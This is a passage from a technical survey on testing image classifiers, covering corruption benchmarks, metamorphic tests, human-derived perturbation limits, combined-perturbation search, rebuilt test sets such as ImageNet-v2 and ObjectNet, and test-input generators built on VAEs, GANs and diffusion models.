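The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, scored 76.7%, with results from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur. On clean images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so its improvement over AlexNet was smaller on corrupted images.

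A low corruption error can reflect high accuracy on clean images. To account for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative score. They subtract a network's error rate on clean images from its error rate on corrupted ones, then divide by the same difference for AlexNet. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, network A 10% and 40%, and network B 30% and 45%. A has the lower corruption error (50 against 56), but fog raises its error rate by 30 points and B's by only 15, so B has the lower relative score (41 against 82). By the relative measure, the networks from AlexNet to ResNet had made almost no progress.

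The labels are valid only if the designers picked severities at which the object is still recognizable. A good score means high average accuracy across those 75 settings, with each corruption weighted equally. That average may be of little use to the maker of a warehouse robot, whose cameras never operate in snow or frost.

### Metamorphic tests

Instead of an oracle, a metamorphic test uses a rule that connects two answers. *DeepRoad* (2018), which describes a testing tool for self-driving software, gives the general form for a program $p$:

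$$\forall x: \; p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x))$$

Here $f_I$ alters the input and $f_O$ describes how the output should change. For the sine function, $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$, so $f_I$ and $f_O$ can both be negation. For image classifiers, $f_O$ usually leaves the output unchanged.

ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, contains tests of this kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation image into short sequences in which, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, they compute how often the answer changes from one frame to the next:

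$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_j^{(i)}) \neq h(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big]$$

The calculation uses no labels, so, as with local robustness, a network can pass while being consistently wrong.

Driving calls for a looser rule. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle. They altered road scenes in nine ways: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. The tool combines these changes in a search for images that activate more of the network's neurons. Demanding exactly the same angle for the altered scene would produce many false alarms, because a car can usually steer a little more or less without danger. Tian and colleagues therefore accept an altered scene if

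$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i')^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human driver's angle for the original scene, $\theta_i'$ is the network's angle for the altered one, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original scenes. If the network is typically off by 3 degrees and $\lambda$ is 4, it may be off by up to 6 degrees on an altered scene. The test found thousands of errors in three of the best networks from a public driving competition.

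The tolerance grows with the network's ordinary error, so a network that steers poorly faces an easier test than one that steers well. The rule also has to suit the alteration. Fog doesn't move the road, so the original steering angle still applies. Shifting or rotating the picture imitates a different camera position, which may require a different angle. The tolerance covers only small differences of this kind.

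If a plain metamorphic relation is sound and the system's two answers violate it, at least one of them is wrong. Answers that satisfy the relation are consistent with each other but may both be wrong.

### How large a change to allow

Each of these methods needs a limit on how much it changes an image. If the limit is too low, the test covers only changes that hardly anyone would notice. If it is too high, some of the altered images no longer match their labels. The settings of the image-editing program are a poor guide for choosing the limit, because the same brightening that washes out a car in a sunny photograph can reveal one in a dark photograph.

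Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that an alteration which doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the network's either. They measure its visible effect with visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered copy:

$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

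To find out how much change people tolerate, Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 crowdworkers for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether there was a car. They prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of eight alterations, and five people judged every image, giving 80,000 answers. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers then sorted the altered images by $\Delta_v$ and set one limit where human accuracy first fell significantly below its level on the originals. They set another where people's answers began to differ from those given for the originals, whether or not the answers were correct.

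On ImageNet, the accuracy limit ranged from 0.48 for colour jitter, which shifts an image's colours at random, to 0.98 for defocus blur. People tolerated frost up to 0.84 on ImageNet but only up to 0.61 on CIFAR-10's tiny images, so a tester can't reuse one dataset's limit for another.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks and required each to be at least as accurate on images altered within the limit as on the originals, with 95% confidence. None passed, but the rule was extremely strict. ResNet-50 identified cars correctly in 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy copies, a loss of 0.45 percentage points. The estimate of that loss had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, the network could have passed only by scoring a full point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would have put its accuracy above 100%.

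One network got 99.1% of the car decisions right on the JPEG-compressed images of CIFAR-10-C, a smaller counterpart to ImageNet-C, and ranked first of seven. But the benchmark's images were compressed much less than the most that people could tolerate. Across the full range that people tolerated, the network's accuracy was 94.4%, and it ranked fifth by loss of accuracy.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with 7,718 people, 14 corruptions and 16 categories of object. They also divided the $\Delta_v$ scale into 40 equal bins and counted how many contained at least 20 ImageNet-C images. The share ranged from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C had almost no images below 0.5, so its noise score says very little about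 mild noise. Shen and colleagues instead average accuracy evenly over the whole scale. If $s(v)$ is a smooth curve fitted to the accuracy at each level of visible change $v$, the score is

$$\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv$$

None of the 21 networks tested matched human accuracy along the entire scale. Under Gaussian noise, however, the best three were more accurate than people once $\Delta_v$ exceeded 0.85. An input may therefore still contain enough information for a network to answer correctly when people can no longer confirm the label by looking.

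Experiments of this size are expensive, but testers can reuse some results across similar types of noise or blur. People's accuracy fell in much the same way under four types of noise, and the same was true of five types of blur, so one experiment could set the limit for each group. The networks' accuracy varied more within a group. When there was a lot of noise, most networks coped better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, so testers still have to test them on both.

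A human limit is good evidence that labels stay correct on average, but it doesn't guarantee the label of every image. Frost within the limit can still hide a small car in the distance. People might recognize more if they saw each image for longer than 200 milliseconds, which would raise the limit. A larger experiment would lower it by detecting smaller drops in accuracy. VIF doesn't work for rotation or other geometric changes, which need a different measure.

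### Several perturbations at once

An image taken on a wet evening can be blurred, dark and noisy at once, and a network that handles each of these separately may fail on the combination. Combining four perturbation types at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, gives $6^4 = 1{,}296$ settings. Testing every setting on 10,000 images takes nearly 13 million classifications.

Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, estimate most of these results instead of measuring them. They describe a setting by its levels, $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_k)$, and give it a robustness score, which is the network's accuracy when every test image undergoes those changes:

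$$r_\sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h(\pi_\sigma(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $\pi_\sigma$ applies all the perturbations in the setting. Of the 1,296 settings, one changes nothing, 20 apply one perturbation, 150 apply two, 500 apply three and 625 apply all four. TestifAI runs only the 171 settings with at most two perturbations.

If perturbations acted independently, Arif and colleagues would expect a network's accuracy under several at once to equal the product of its accuracies under each. For example, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate perturbations would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. They provide a statistical test for whether pairs of perturbations follow this rule. The rule works only if the network is almost perfect on clean images. Their driving-scene network scored 82.2% on clean images, so two completely harmless perturbations would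 leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but the rule would predict 67.6%.

TestifAI therefore trains a second model, a random forest that averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, on the measured results. Each training example consists of a setting and whether the network classified one image correctly under it. The forest then predicts the network's accuracy under untested settings.

Arif and colleagues checked the predictions by running every setting on five tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. With three perturbations there are 216 settings, of which TestifAI measures 91 and predicts 125. More than 90% of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true accuracy. That figure includes the settings used for training, where small errors are expected, so as many as one in six of the 125 predictions could have been off by more than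 0.1.

They report an error below 7% for averages over groups of settings. Predictions for the hardest group, with all three perturbations at level 3 or higher, were off by as much as 10.9 percentage points on one task. Some error is expected there because a random forest averages results in its training data and can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest of them. If a third perturbation pushes the network's accuracy below that level, the prediction will be too high. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of three-perturbation tests improved the four-perturbation predictions.

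Skipping the three-perturbation settings cut the number of classifications by 58%. On four of the five tasks, TestifAI increased the total reduction to between 62% and 83% by also ending each test once accuracy stopped changing from one batch of images to the next.

TestifAI doesn't check whether the combined changes leave an image readable. Users can filter settings by kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the altered images as a group with the originals, using features that another network extracts. Arif and colleagues show pairs of altered images with equal KID scores in which only one is recognizable, so the filter is rough.

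*TESTNAV*, by the same team, makes closeness to the originals part of the search. It looks for settings that cost the network a lot of accuracy but leave the images similar to their seeds. For image classifiers, the drop is

$$\delta(\sigma) = \max(r_0 - r_\sigma, \, 0)$$

where $r_0$ is the accuracy on clean images. For similarity, the team uses either KID or SSIM, a formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of two images.

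The two aims conflict, so there is no single best setting. Suppose setting A lowers accuracy by 20 points at a similarity of 0.8, and setting B lowers it by 15 points at 0.7. A is better on both counts, so the tester can ignore B. Setting C lowers accuracy by 30 points at a similarity of 0.5, so neither A nor C is better on both counts. The Pareto front consists of the settings for which no other setting is better on both counts.

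TESTNAV approximates the front with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 110 random settings, measures each one, and creates new candidates by mixing and slightly changing the levels of existing ones. It keeps the candidates closest to the front and, among equals, those in less crowded parts of the front. It then repeats the process with the candidates it kept.

For the image experiment, the team used a network that correctly classifies 86.7% of the 10,000 validation images in Tiny-ImageNet. They perturbed the images with speckle noise, glass blur, brightness changes and pixelation. They first ran all 1,296 settings and found that 27 were on the true front. They then scored each search method on how quickly it found those 27. A method that found them all almost immediately would score near 1, and random search would score about 0.5.

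| Search method | Score with SSIM | Score with KID |
|---|---|---|
| TESTNAV | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| Greedy search | 0.557 | 0.464 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 0.540 | 0.552 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.503 |

The greedy search and the genetic algorithm combined the two aims into one number, the lower of accuracy drop and similarity, which steered them towards the middle of the front. But a version of TESTNAV that optimized only for similarity scored at least 0.61 on every task, which beats all three competing methods on images. Much of the front evidently lies among mild settings, and some of these may reduce the network's accuracy very little. A tester would still have to choose which part of the front matters.

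The choice of similarity measure also changes which settings count as informative. With SSIM, 21 of the 27 settings on the front used one or two perturbations, whereas with KID, 16 of the 27 used three or four. Both measures give one score for a whole test set, so a setting with a good score can still ruin some images.

TESTNAV had to measure between 36% and 89% of all settings to find the entire front, depending on the task and the similarity measure. That is at least 464 settings, compared with the 171 that TestifAI measures. However, TESTNAV measures all of its results rather than forecasting any of them.

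### Four generators compared

The methods for combined perturbations apply the same change to every test image, but many test generators tailor the change to each seed, the input they start from. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed et al., 2025) compares four of these generators. DeepHunter makes many random changes to a seed and favours those that activate new parts of the network. DeepFault identifies neurons that are often active when the network is wrong, then changes the seed's pixels to activate them more strongly. AdvGAN trains a separate network that produces a damaging perturbation in one step. Sinvad searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

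The researchers ran each tool on 1,000 correctly classified seeds from each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a larger network for each more complex dataset. Each cell in the table gives the results in that order. Naturalness is the LPIPS distance between an altered image and its seed, which compares features that a trained network extracts from the two images. Lower values mean the images are closer. Diversity is the standard deviation of the size of the changes.

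| Generator | Seeds that led to a failure (%) | Naturalness (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71 / 72 / 34 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.64 / 1.81 / 4.56 | 2 / 46 / 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1 / 90 / 43 | 0.17 / 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.02 / 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.2 / 1 / 743 |
| AdvGAN | 99 / 84 / 32 | 0.12 / 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.72 / 0.10 | 16 / 25 / 60 |
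| Sinvad | 89 / 52 / 100 | 0.29 / 0.56 / 0.94 | 1.45 / 4.93 / 0 | 58 / 87 / 540 |

No tool was best on every dataset. AdvGAN did very well on digits and was by far the fastest on ImageNet, but it found failures for only a third of the ImageNet seeds. DeepFault was almost useless on MNIST but the most effective tool on CIFAR-10. Sinvad's 100% score on ImageNet is meaningless because its autoencoder couldn't reproduce such complex photographs, and the tool generated invalid images, some of them plain black.

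Few of the images DeepHunter generated caused failures. On CIFAR-10, it found a failure for 72% of the seeds, but only 6% of its images caused one, so it must have generated an average of at least 12 images per seed. On ImageNet, it took 18 minutes per image.

Mzoughi and colleagues assumed that the changes preserved the labels and didn't ask people to check. This matters most for Sinvad, which often changed the digit in Riccio and Tonella's study, so its 89% on MNIST may include many correct answers that the test counted as errors. The other measures are approximate too. LPIPS measures closeness to the seed, so a natural photograph of something else would score badly. The diversity figure measures how much the changes vary in size, so a tool that only added varying amounts of noise would score well.

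### The neighbourhood of the seeds

All these methods explore only the area around their seeds. If no seed shows a 7 with a bar through its stem, blur, noise and rotation will not add one. Sinvad can move further from a seed than the tools that change pixels, but its autoencoder learned what digits look like from the available images, so it is unlikely to produce a style missing from them. Mzoughi and colleagues narrowed the search further by selecting only seeds that the network already classifies correctly, which leaves out the area around every image it gets wrong.

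Arif and colleagues criticize earlier generators for altering only a small set of seeds, which limits the variety of the tests. Their method uses the entire test set and many more combinations of changes, but it doesn't add seeds from outside that set. Running all 1,296 settings on MNIST's test images would produce almost 13 million images, all in the handwriting of the same 535 people.

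## Where do inputs for generalization testing come from?

Testers can collect new inputs or generate them. Collected photographs can contain variations that nobody thought to ask for, but people have to find and label them. Generated images take less work to produce, and how new they are depends on the program that makes them.

### Rebuilding a test set

The mildest generalization test uses new images that resemble the original test images as closely as possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built such tests by repeating the steps that produced the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and asked crowdworkers to pick out those that showed the intended object. The finished set has 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the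 larger collection that the original set came from, and two of the researchers labelled them following the original instructions.

Every network they tested lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a network's error rate $L_S$ on the old images and its error rate $L_{S'}$ on the new ones into three parts:

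$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the populations from which the old and new images were drawn. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point, far too little to explain the drop. The adaptivity gap arises when developers tune their networks to the old test images. The more accurate, mostly newer networks tended to lose less, whereas if tuning explained the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, because their developers had the most chances to tune. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to a difference between the two populations, though they concede that tuning might have inflated every network's old score by a similar amount.

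Researchers assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and found that the results were sensitive to the choice of images. Each set used a different selection rule based on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who pick an image as an example of its class.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
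| Match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but a tester could use them to argue that the networks generalize badly, fairly well or perfectly, depending on which one they chose. The large drop in the first row is also puzzling. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, and images matched to them on that measure should have been no harder to recognize.

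Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attribute most of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-v2 to noise in how its Flickr photographs were matched to ImageNet photographs. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so some mediocre Flickr photographs scored well by chance and were matched with clearer ImageNet photographs that had the same score. With more ratings, the scores of these Flickr photographs would have tended to fall.

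In a simplified model with $n$ workers per image, the true selection frequencies $s$ in the new set follow the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

where $p_1$ is the distribution in the original test set, $p_{\text{Flickr}}$ is the distribution in the pool of candidates, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the pool's curve. With ten workers and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, 29% of the weight falls on the pool's distribution instead of the intended one.

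Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers rate each image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new ones were harder to recognize. Correcting for this difference accounted for 8.1 of the 11.7 points in the average drop, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. When they repeated the original matching with five ratings per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected under their explanation.

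Their correction applies only to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the original images and on the new ones that were hardest for the networks, so the added difficulty there seems specific to the networks. Anyone who collects a new test set therefore needs to measure how recognizable its images are, with many ratings per image, before blaming a drop in accuracy on poor generalization.

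### Changing the conditions on purpose

Photographs on the web tend to show objects in their usual places and positions. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected a test set that breaks this pattern. Crowdworkers photographed objects in their own homes with a phone app, which named an object without showing an example. The app randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations for the object, and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees), so a teapot might be photographed on its side in a bathroom. A box on the camera screen helped workers line up the object.

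The workers took 95,824 photographs, of which 50,000 passed a manual check. The most common problem was that workers who didn't have the object photographed it on a screen. The set covers 313 kinds of household object, including 113 that are also ImageNet classes. On those shared classes, six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time.

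Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to background, rotation and viewpoint. For each class, they ranked the backgrounds by the network's accuracy, then averaged the accuracies at each rank over all classes. The top-ranked backgrounds beat the bottom-ranked by 15 points. The same method gave gaps of 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But ranking creates a gap even when the background makes no difference. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per background. If a network's true accuracy were 29% on all four backgrounds, chance would still separate the highest and lowest measured accuracies by about 15 points on average. For three viewpoints, the gap from chance would be roughly 10 points.

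A retraining experiment gives better evidence that ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's by more than something superficial, such as the colours phone cameras produce. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on eight ObjectNet images per class, which raised its accuracy on the classes the two datasets share from 29% to 39%. Using 64 images per class raised it to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points.

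Part of the drop has a different cause. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticizes the test for giving networks whole, cluttered scenes when their task was to name a single object. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), cropping the photographs to the labelled object improved performance by 20–30%. Cropping also removes most of the background, which ObjectNet varies on purpose, so clutter may not account for the whole improvement. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) recommends labelling every object in each picture, so that a network gets credit for correctly naming any of them. It still recommends ObjectNet as a realistic test because it varies objects and viewpoints more than ImageNet does.

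The ObjectNet photographs took about 1.5 minutes each to shoot, or roughly 2,400 hours in total, and people then had to check them all. Some image generators produce a picture in less than a millisecond.

### Editing a drawing or a latent vector

Changing pixels at random almost never turns one readable digit into a different readable digit, so test generators work on a more compact description of the image.

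Model-based generators create inputs from a human-designed description. DeepJanus, introduced in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), traces a digit as a set of curves, moves their control points, and turns the result back into pixels. Moving a point can lengthen or bend a stroke, so the result still looks drawn. The tool searches for pairs of similar digits to which the network responds differently, such as a 5 that it classifies correctly and a slightly altered 5 that it classifies as a 6. It also tries to make the pairs differ from one another. Together, the pairs map what the paper calls the frontier of behaviours.

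Since complex photographs are hard to describe in curves, generative tools learn a description from example images instead. *SINVAD* (2020) presents a tool that does this with a variational autoencoder. The tool encodes an existing image as a latent vector (a list of numbers), adds random noise to it, and decodes the result into a new image. It then searches among such vectors for images that confuse the network. The tester doesn't have to write a description by hand, but can't choose which feature the noise will change.

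### One search, step by step

Maryam and colleagues used one search program with several kinds of image generator, which makes it a convenient example. It runs as follows:

1. The program generates an image from a seed vector $z$ and checks that the classifier gives it the expected class. If not, it discards the seed.
2. It makes 25 mutated copies of the vector, $z' = z + \delta\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\delta$ is the size of the step.
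3. It generates an image from each copy and computes its fitness from the classifier's scores.
4. It keeps the ten vectors with the lowest fitness. To replace the other 15, it repeatedly joins the front of one surviving vector to the back of another and mutates the result. It also limits each number to the range that occurred when the generator was trained.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until an image has negative fitness or 250 rounds have passed.

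The fitness of an image $x$ is the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class:

$$\mathrm{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

Suppose the seed shows a 5, and the classifier gives 0.70 to "5" and 0.20 to "6", so the fitness is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. A mutated copy with scores of 0.48 and 0.45 has a fitness of 0.03, so the program keeps it for the next round. If one of its descendants scores 0.44 for "5" and 0.50 for "6", the fitness is −0.06 and the program reports a failure. When a round brings no improvement, the program doubles the step size $\delta$ to escape a dead end, then restores the original value after the next improvement.

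As with Sinvad's house numbers, a 5 that has turned into a clear 6 also counts as a failure, so people have to check the results.

### Which generator works best

Maryam and colleagues compared three types of generator on five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. The first was a VAE. The second was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. The third was Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from a written prompt.

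They tried 100 seeds for each combination, with a small and a large initial step. For each step size, the table gives the number of failures that human assessors judged valid and still in the seed's class. Only these failures can serve as tests with the original label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
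| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| Teddy bears | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| Pizzas | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

The diffusion model was clearly best on photographs. On CIFAR-10 with the large step, it produced about seven times as many usable tests as the GAN (37 against 5). Maryam and colleagues report up to 32 times as many, apparently because they mistook the difference between the two counts for their ratio.

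The simpler generators did poorly on photographs because they couldn't generate them well. The classifier recognized only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears, so the search had only those 14 to start from. It recognized 99 of the VAE's 100 handwritten digits. Digits vary in a few regular ways, such as slant and thickness, which a small model can learn. Stable Diffusion was trained on colour pictures and had to be adapted to tiny grey ones, and Maryam and colleagues suggest that such simple images give it too little detail.

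The simpler models are also faster. A full search of 250 rounds generates 6,250 images. At the benchmark's average speeds, generating them takes under two seconds for the VAE on handwritten digits and about 100 minutes for the diffusion model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each design, because Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on other pictures but trained the VAEs from scratch. Some of Stable Diffusion's advantage on photographs could come from that earlier training. They also conclude that larger steps don't clearly harm validity or label preservation, but for the diffusion model on house numbers, the larger step cut the share of valid failures from 39% to 23%, and the share of those that kept their label from 58% to 18%.

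### Blending two classes

Mimicry, a tool by Weissl and colleagues, searches for inputs near the decision boundary, where the classifier's top-scoring class changes. Most searches change an image in random directions until this happens, but Mimicry moves it towards the class with the second-highest score. If a picture of a 5 gets its second-highest score for "6", the tool generates a 6 and mixes some of its features into the 5.

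Mimicry relies on StyleGAN, a type of GAN that organizes its latent vector into layers. Roughly speaking, the early layers control shape and perspective, the middle ones control texture, and the last ones control colour. If $w_0$ belongs to the source image and $w_g$ to the rival, the blend is

$$w' = \kappa w_0 + (1-\kappa)w_g$$

with a separate weight $\kappa$ for each layer. The program can therefore take 40% of the rival's shape and none of its colour. It searches for weights that minimize

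$$\frac{|\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2|}{\hat{y}_1 + \hat{y}_2}$$

where $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the classifier's scores for the source class and its rival. Scores of 0.70 and 0.20 give 0.56, while 0.49 and 0.47 give 0.02. A second objective favours weights that differ from those already tried. The final image may fall on either side of the boundary, so it isn't necessarily a failure.

Weissl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad and DeepJanus, allowing 15,000 classifier predictions per image. Mimicry's images were closest to a tie on all five datasets, although its lead over Sinvad on handwritten digits could be due to chance. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for Mimicry, Sinvad and DeepJanus, in that order. "Escaped" means that the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two. The other two columns are based on responses from about 20 people per dataset,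 who saw ten images from each tool.

| Dataset | Escaped | People recognized some class | People recognized the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 / 1 / 2 | 97 / 79 / 83 | 46 / 36 / 69 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0 / 5 / 13 | 94 / 76 / 82 | 42 / 27 / 27 |
| House numbers | 1 / 23 / 28 | 87 / 67 / 79 | 24 / 13 / 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 / 30 / – | 80 / 59 / – | 47 / 26 / – |
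| ImageNet (ten animal classes) | 7 / 59 / – | 71 / 71 / – | 19 / 24 / – |

Mimicry finds the border between two chosen classes, as it was designed to, but it is less suitable for a test that reuses the original label. DeepJanus kept the original class visible more often than Mimicry did on both digit datasets, and Sinvad did so on ImageNet. Weissl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mostly blurs ImageNet photographs, which people can still recognize, whereas Mimicry can mix two animals into one that nobody has seen before. Mimicry is also slower, taking about 80 seconds for 15,000 predictions on the smaller images, while Sinvad takes 3 to 5 seconds.

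The recognition rates are a lenient measure of validity because people could tick several classes for one image, and any tick counted. An image halfway between a 5 and a 6 could therefore pass even though nobody could confidently label it. If people can't decide between two classes, it is reasonable for a classifier to give both nearly equal scores.

### Pulling images towards the average

One way to get clearer images is to regularize the latent vector, which means holding it closer to typical values. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this with the generators from the Mimicry study. They used truncation, which moves a latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

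$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the vector unchanged, while $\psi = 0.6$ moves it to 60% of its original distance from the average, so an oddly shaped digit becomes more ordinary.

After truncation, the program mixes in features of a rival class and uses a binary search to find the smallest mixture that changes the classifier's answer. For each setting, two people judged whether 25 of these failures were still valid examples of their source class. On handwritten digits, 11 of the 25 were judged valid without truncation, 20 at $\psi = 0.6$, and 17 at $\psi = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, valid examples rose from 13 without truncation to 17 at $\psi = 0.6$, a difference that could easily be chance with so few images. On clothing, 23 were judged valid even without truncation.

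The usable digits also became more alike. Their average LPIPS distance from one another fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at $\psi = 0.6$. An adaptive version avoided this by lowering $\psi$ for each seed only as far as necessary. On handwritten digits, it yielded 15 usable failures from 161 seeds, with an average distance of 0.252, compared with 20 from 455 seeds at a fixed 0.6. On CIFAR-10, it did not reduce the number of seeds needed per usable failure.

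Merabishvili and colleagues also tried skipping the mixing and just lowering $\psi$ until the answer changed. On clothing, this produced 25 usable failures from 93 seeds, the best rate in the study.

Truncation helps fill a test set with readable images by making the images more typical. A generalization test also needs unusual readable images, which strong truncation makes less likely.

### Generating from a written requirement

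All of these searches start from a seed and try to find when the classifier's answer changes. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a sentence of the form "If *precondition*, then the system shall *postcondition*". The precondition specifies what to draw, and the postcondition specifies which answers to accept.

One of their requirements states that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the driving network shall not accelerate. To test it, the researchers proceed in four steps:

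1. They label the network's training images with standard phrases, such as "in the same lane". For driving scenes, a program derives the phrases from a map of the objects in each scene. For faces and animals, a model that answers questions about pictures supplies them.
2. They select the images that satisfy the precondition and use them to fine-tune Flux, a large diffusion model.
3. They prompt the fine-tuned model with the precondition to get new images.
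4. They run the driving network on those images and count any positive acceleration as a failure.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 such requirements for four datasets and report that the generated images often satisfied the preconditions and exposed faults. They class 12 of them as robustness requirements, for example that a very thick 3 must still count as a 3. But the tool generates a new 3 instead of thickening an existing one, so these tests check generalization too.

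The postcondition serves as an oracle, so no one has to label each image, but it is only as accurate as the generator. If the generated image shows an empty road instead of a nearby car, accelerating is correct and the test reports a false failure. Mozumder and colleagues reduce this risk for driving by writing cautious requirements. They start from a law that requires a following distance of more than 10 metres, so an image that slightly misses the requested distance will usually still show a car that is too close.

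The oracle can also be too lenient. Another requirement is that an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get one of ImageNet's 59 bird labels, so a network that labels a hen as a pelican passes. Such a requirement can expose errors, but it can't confirm that a label is correct.

### How new are the generated images?

A generator can combine features of its training images in new ways. If those images include thick digits and left-leaning digits, it may produce a thick, left-leaning 4 even if no training image shows one. But like Sinvad's autoencoder, it is unlikely to produce a style that its training images lack. If every 4 in the training set has an open top, the generator will draw open 4s, and a classifier trained on the same set may pass every generated test and still misread the closed 4s that many people write.

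Generators are commonly trained on the classifier's own training data. Maryam and colleagues trained or fine-tuned each generator this way to make the comparison fair, and Weissl and colleagues did the same when they trained StyleGANs for digits and clothing. This makes the images more realistic, but the generator and the classifier then share the gaps in that data.

A large pretrained model was trained on far more images than the classifier, so it could in principle fill some of those gaps. When Mozumder and colleagues prompted Flux without fine-tuning it, the pictures included oncoming cars and changes in camera height, neither of which matched the training images. They treated this as a defect and fine-tuned the model to remove it, because they wanted tests that stay close to the training data. A different camera height may well be outside the product's scope, but most cars will meet oncoming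 traffic, so a generalization test could reasonably include it.

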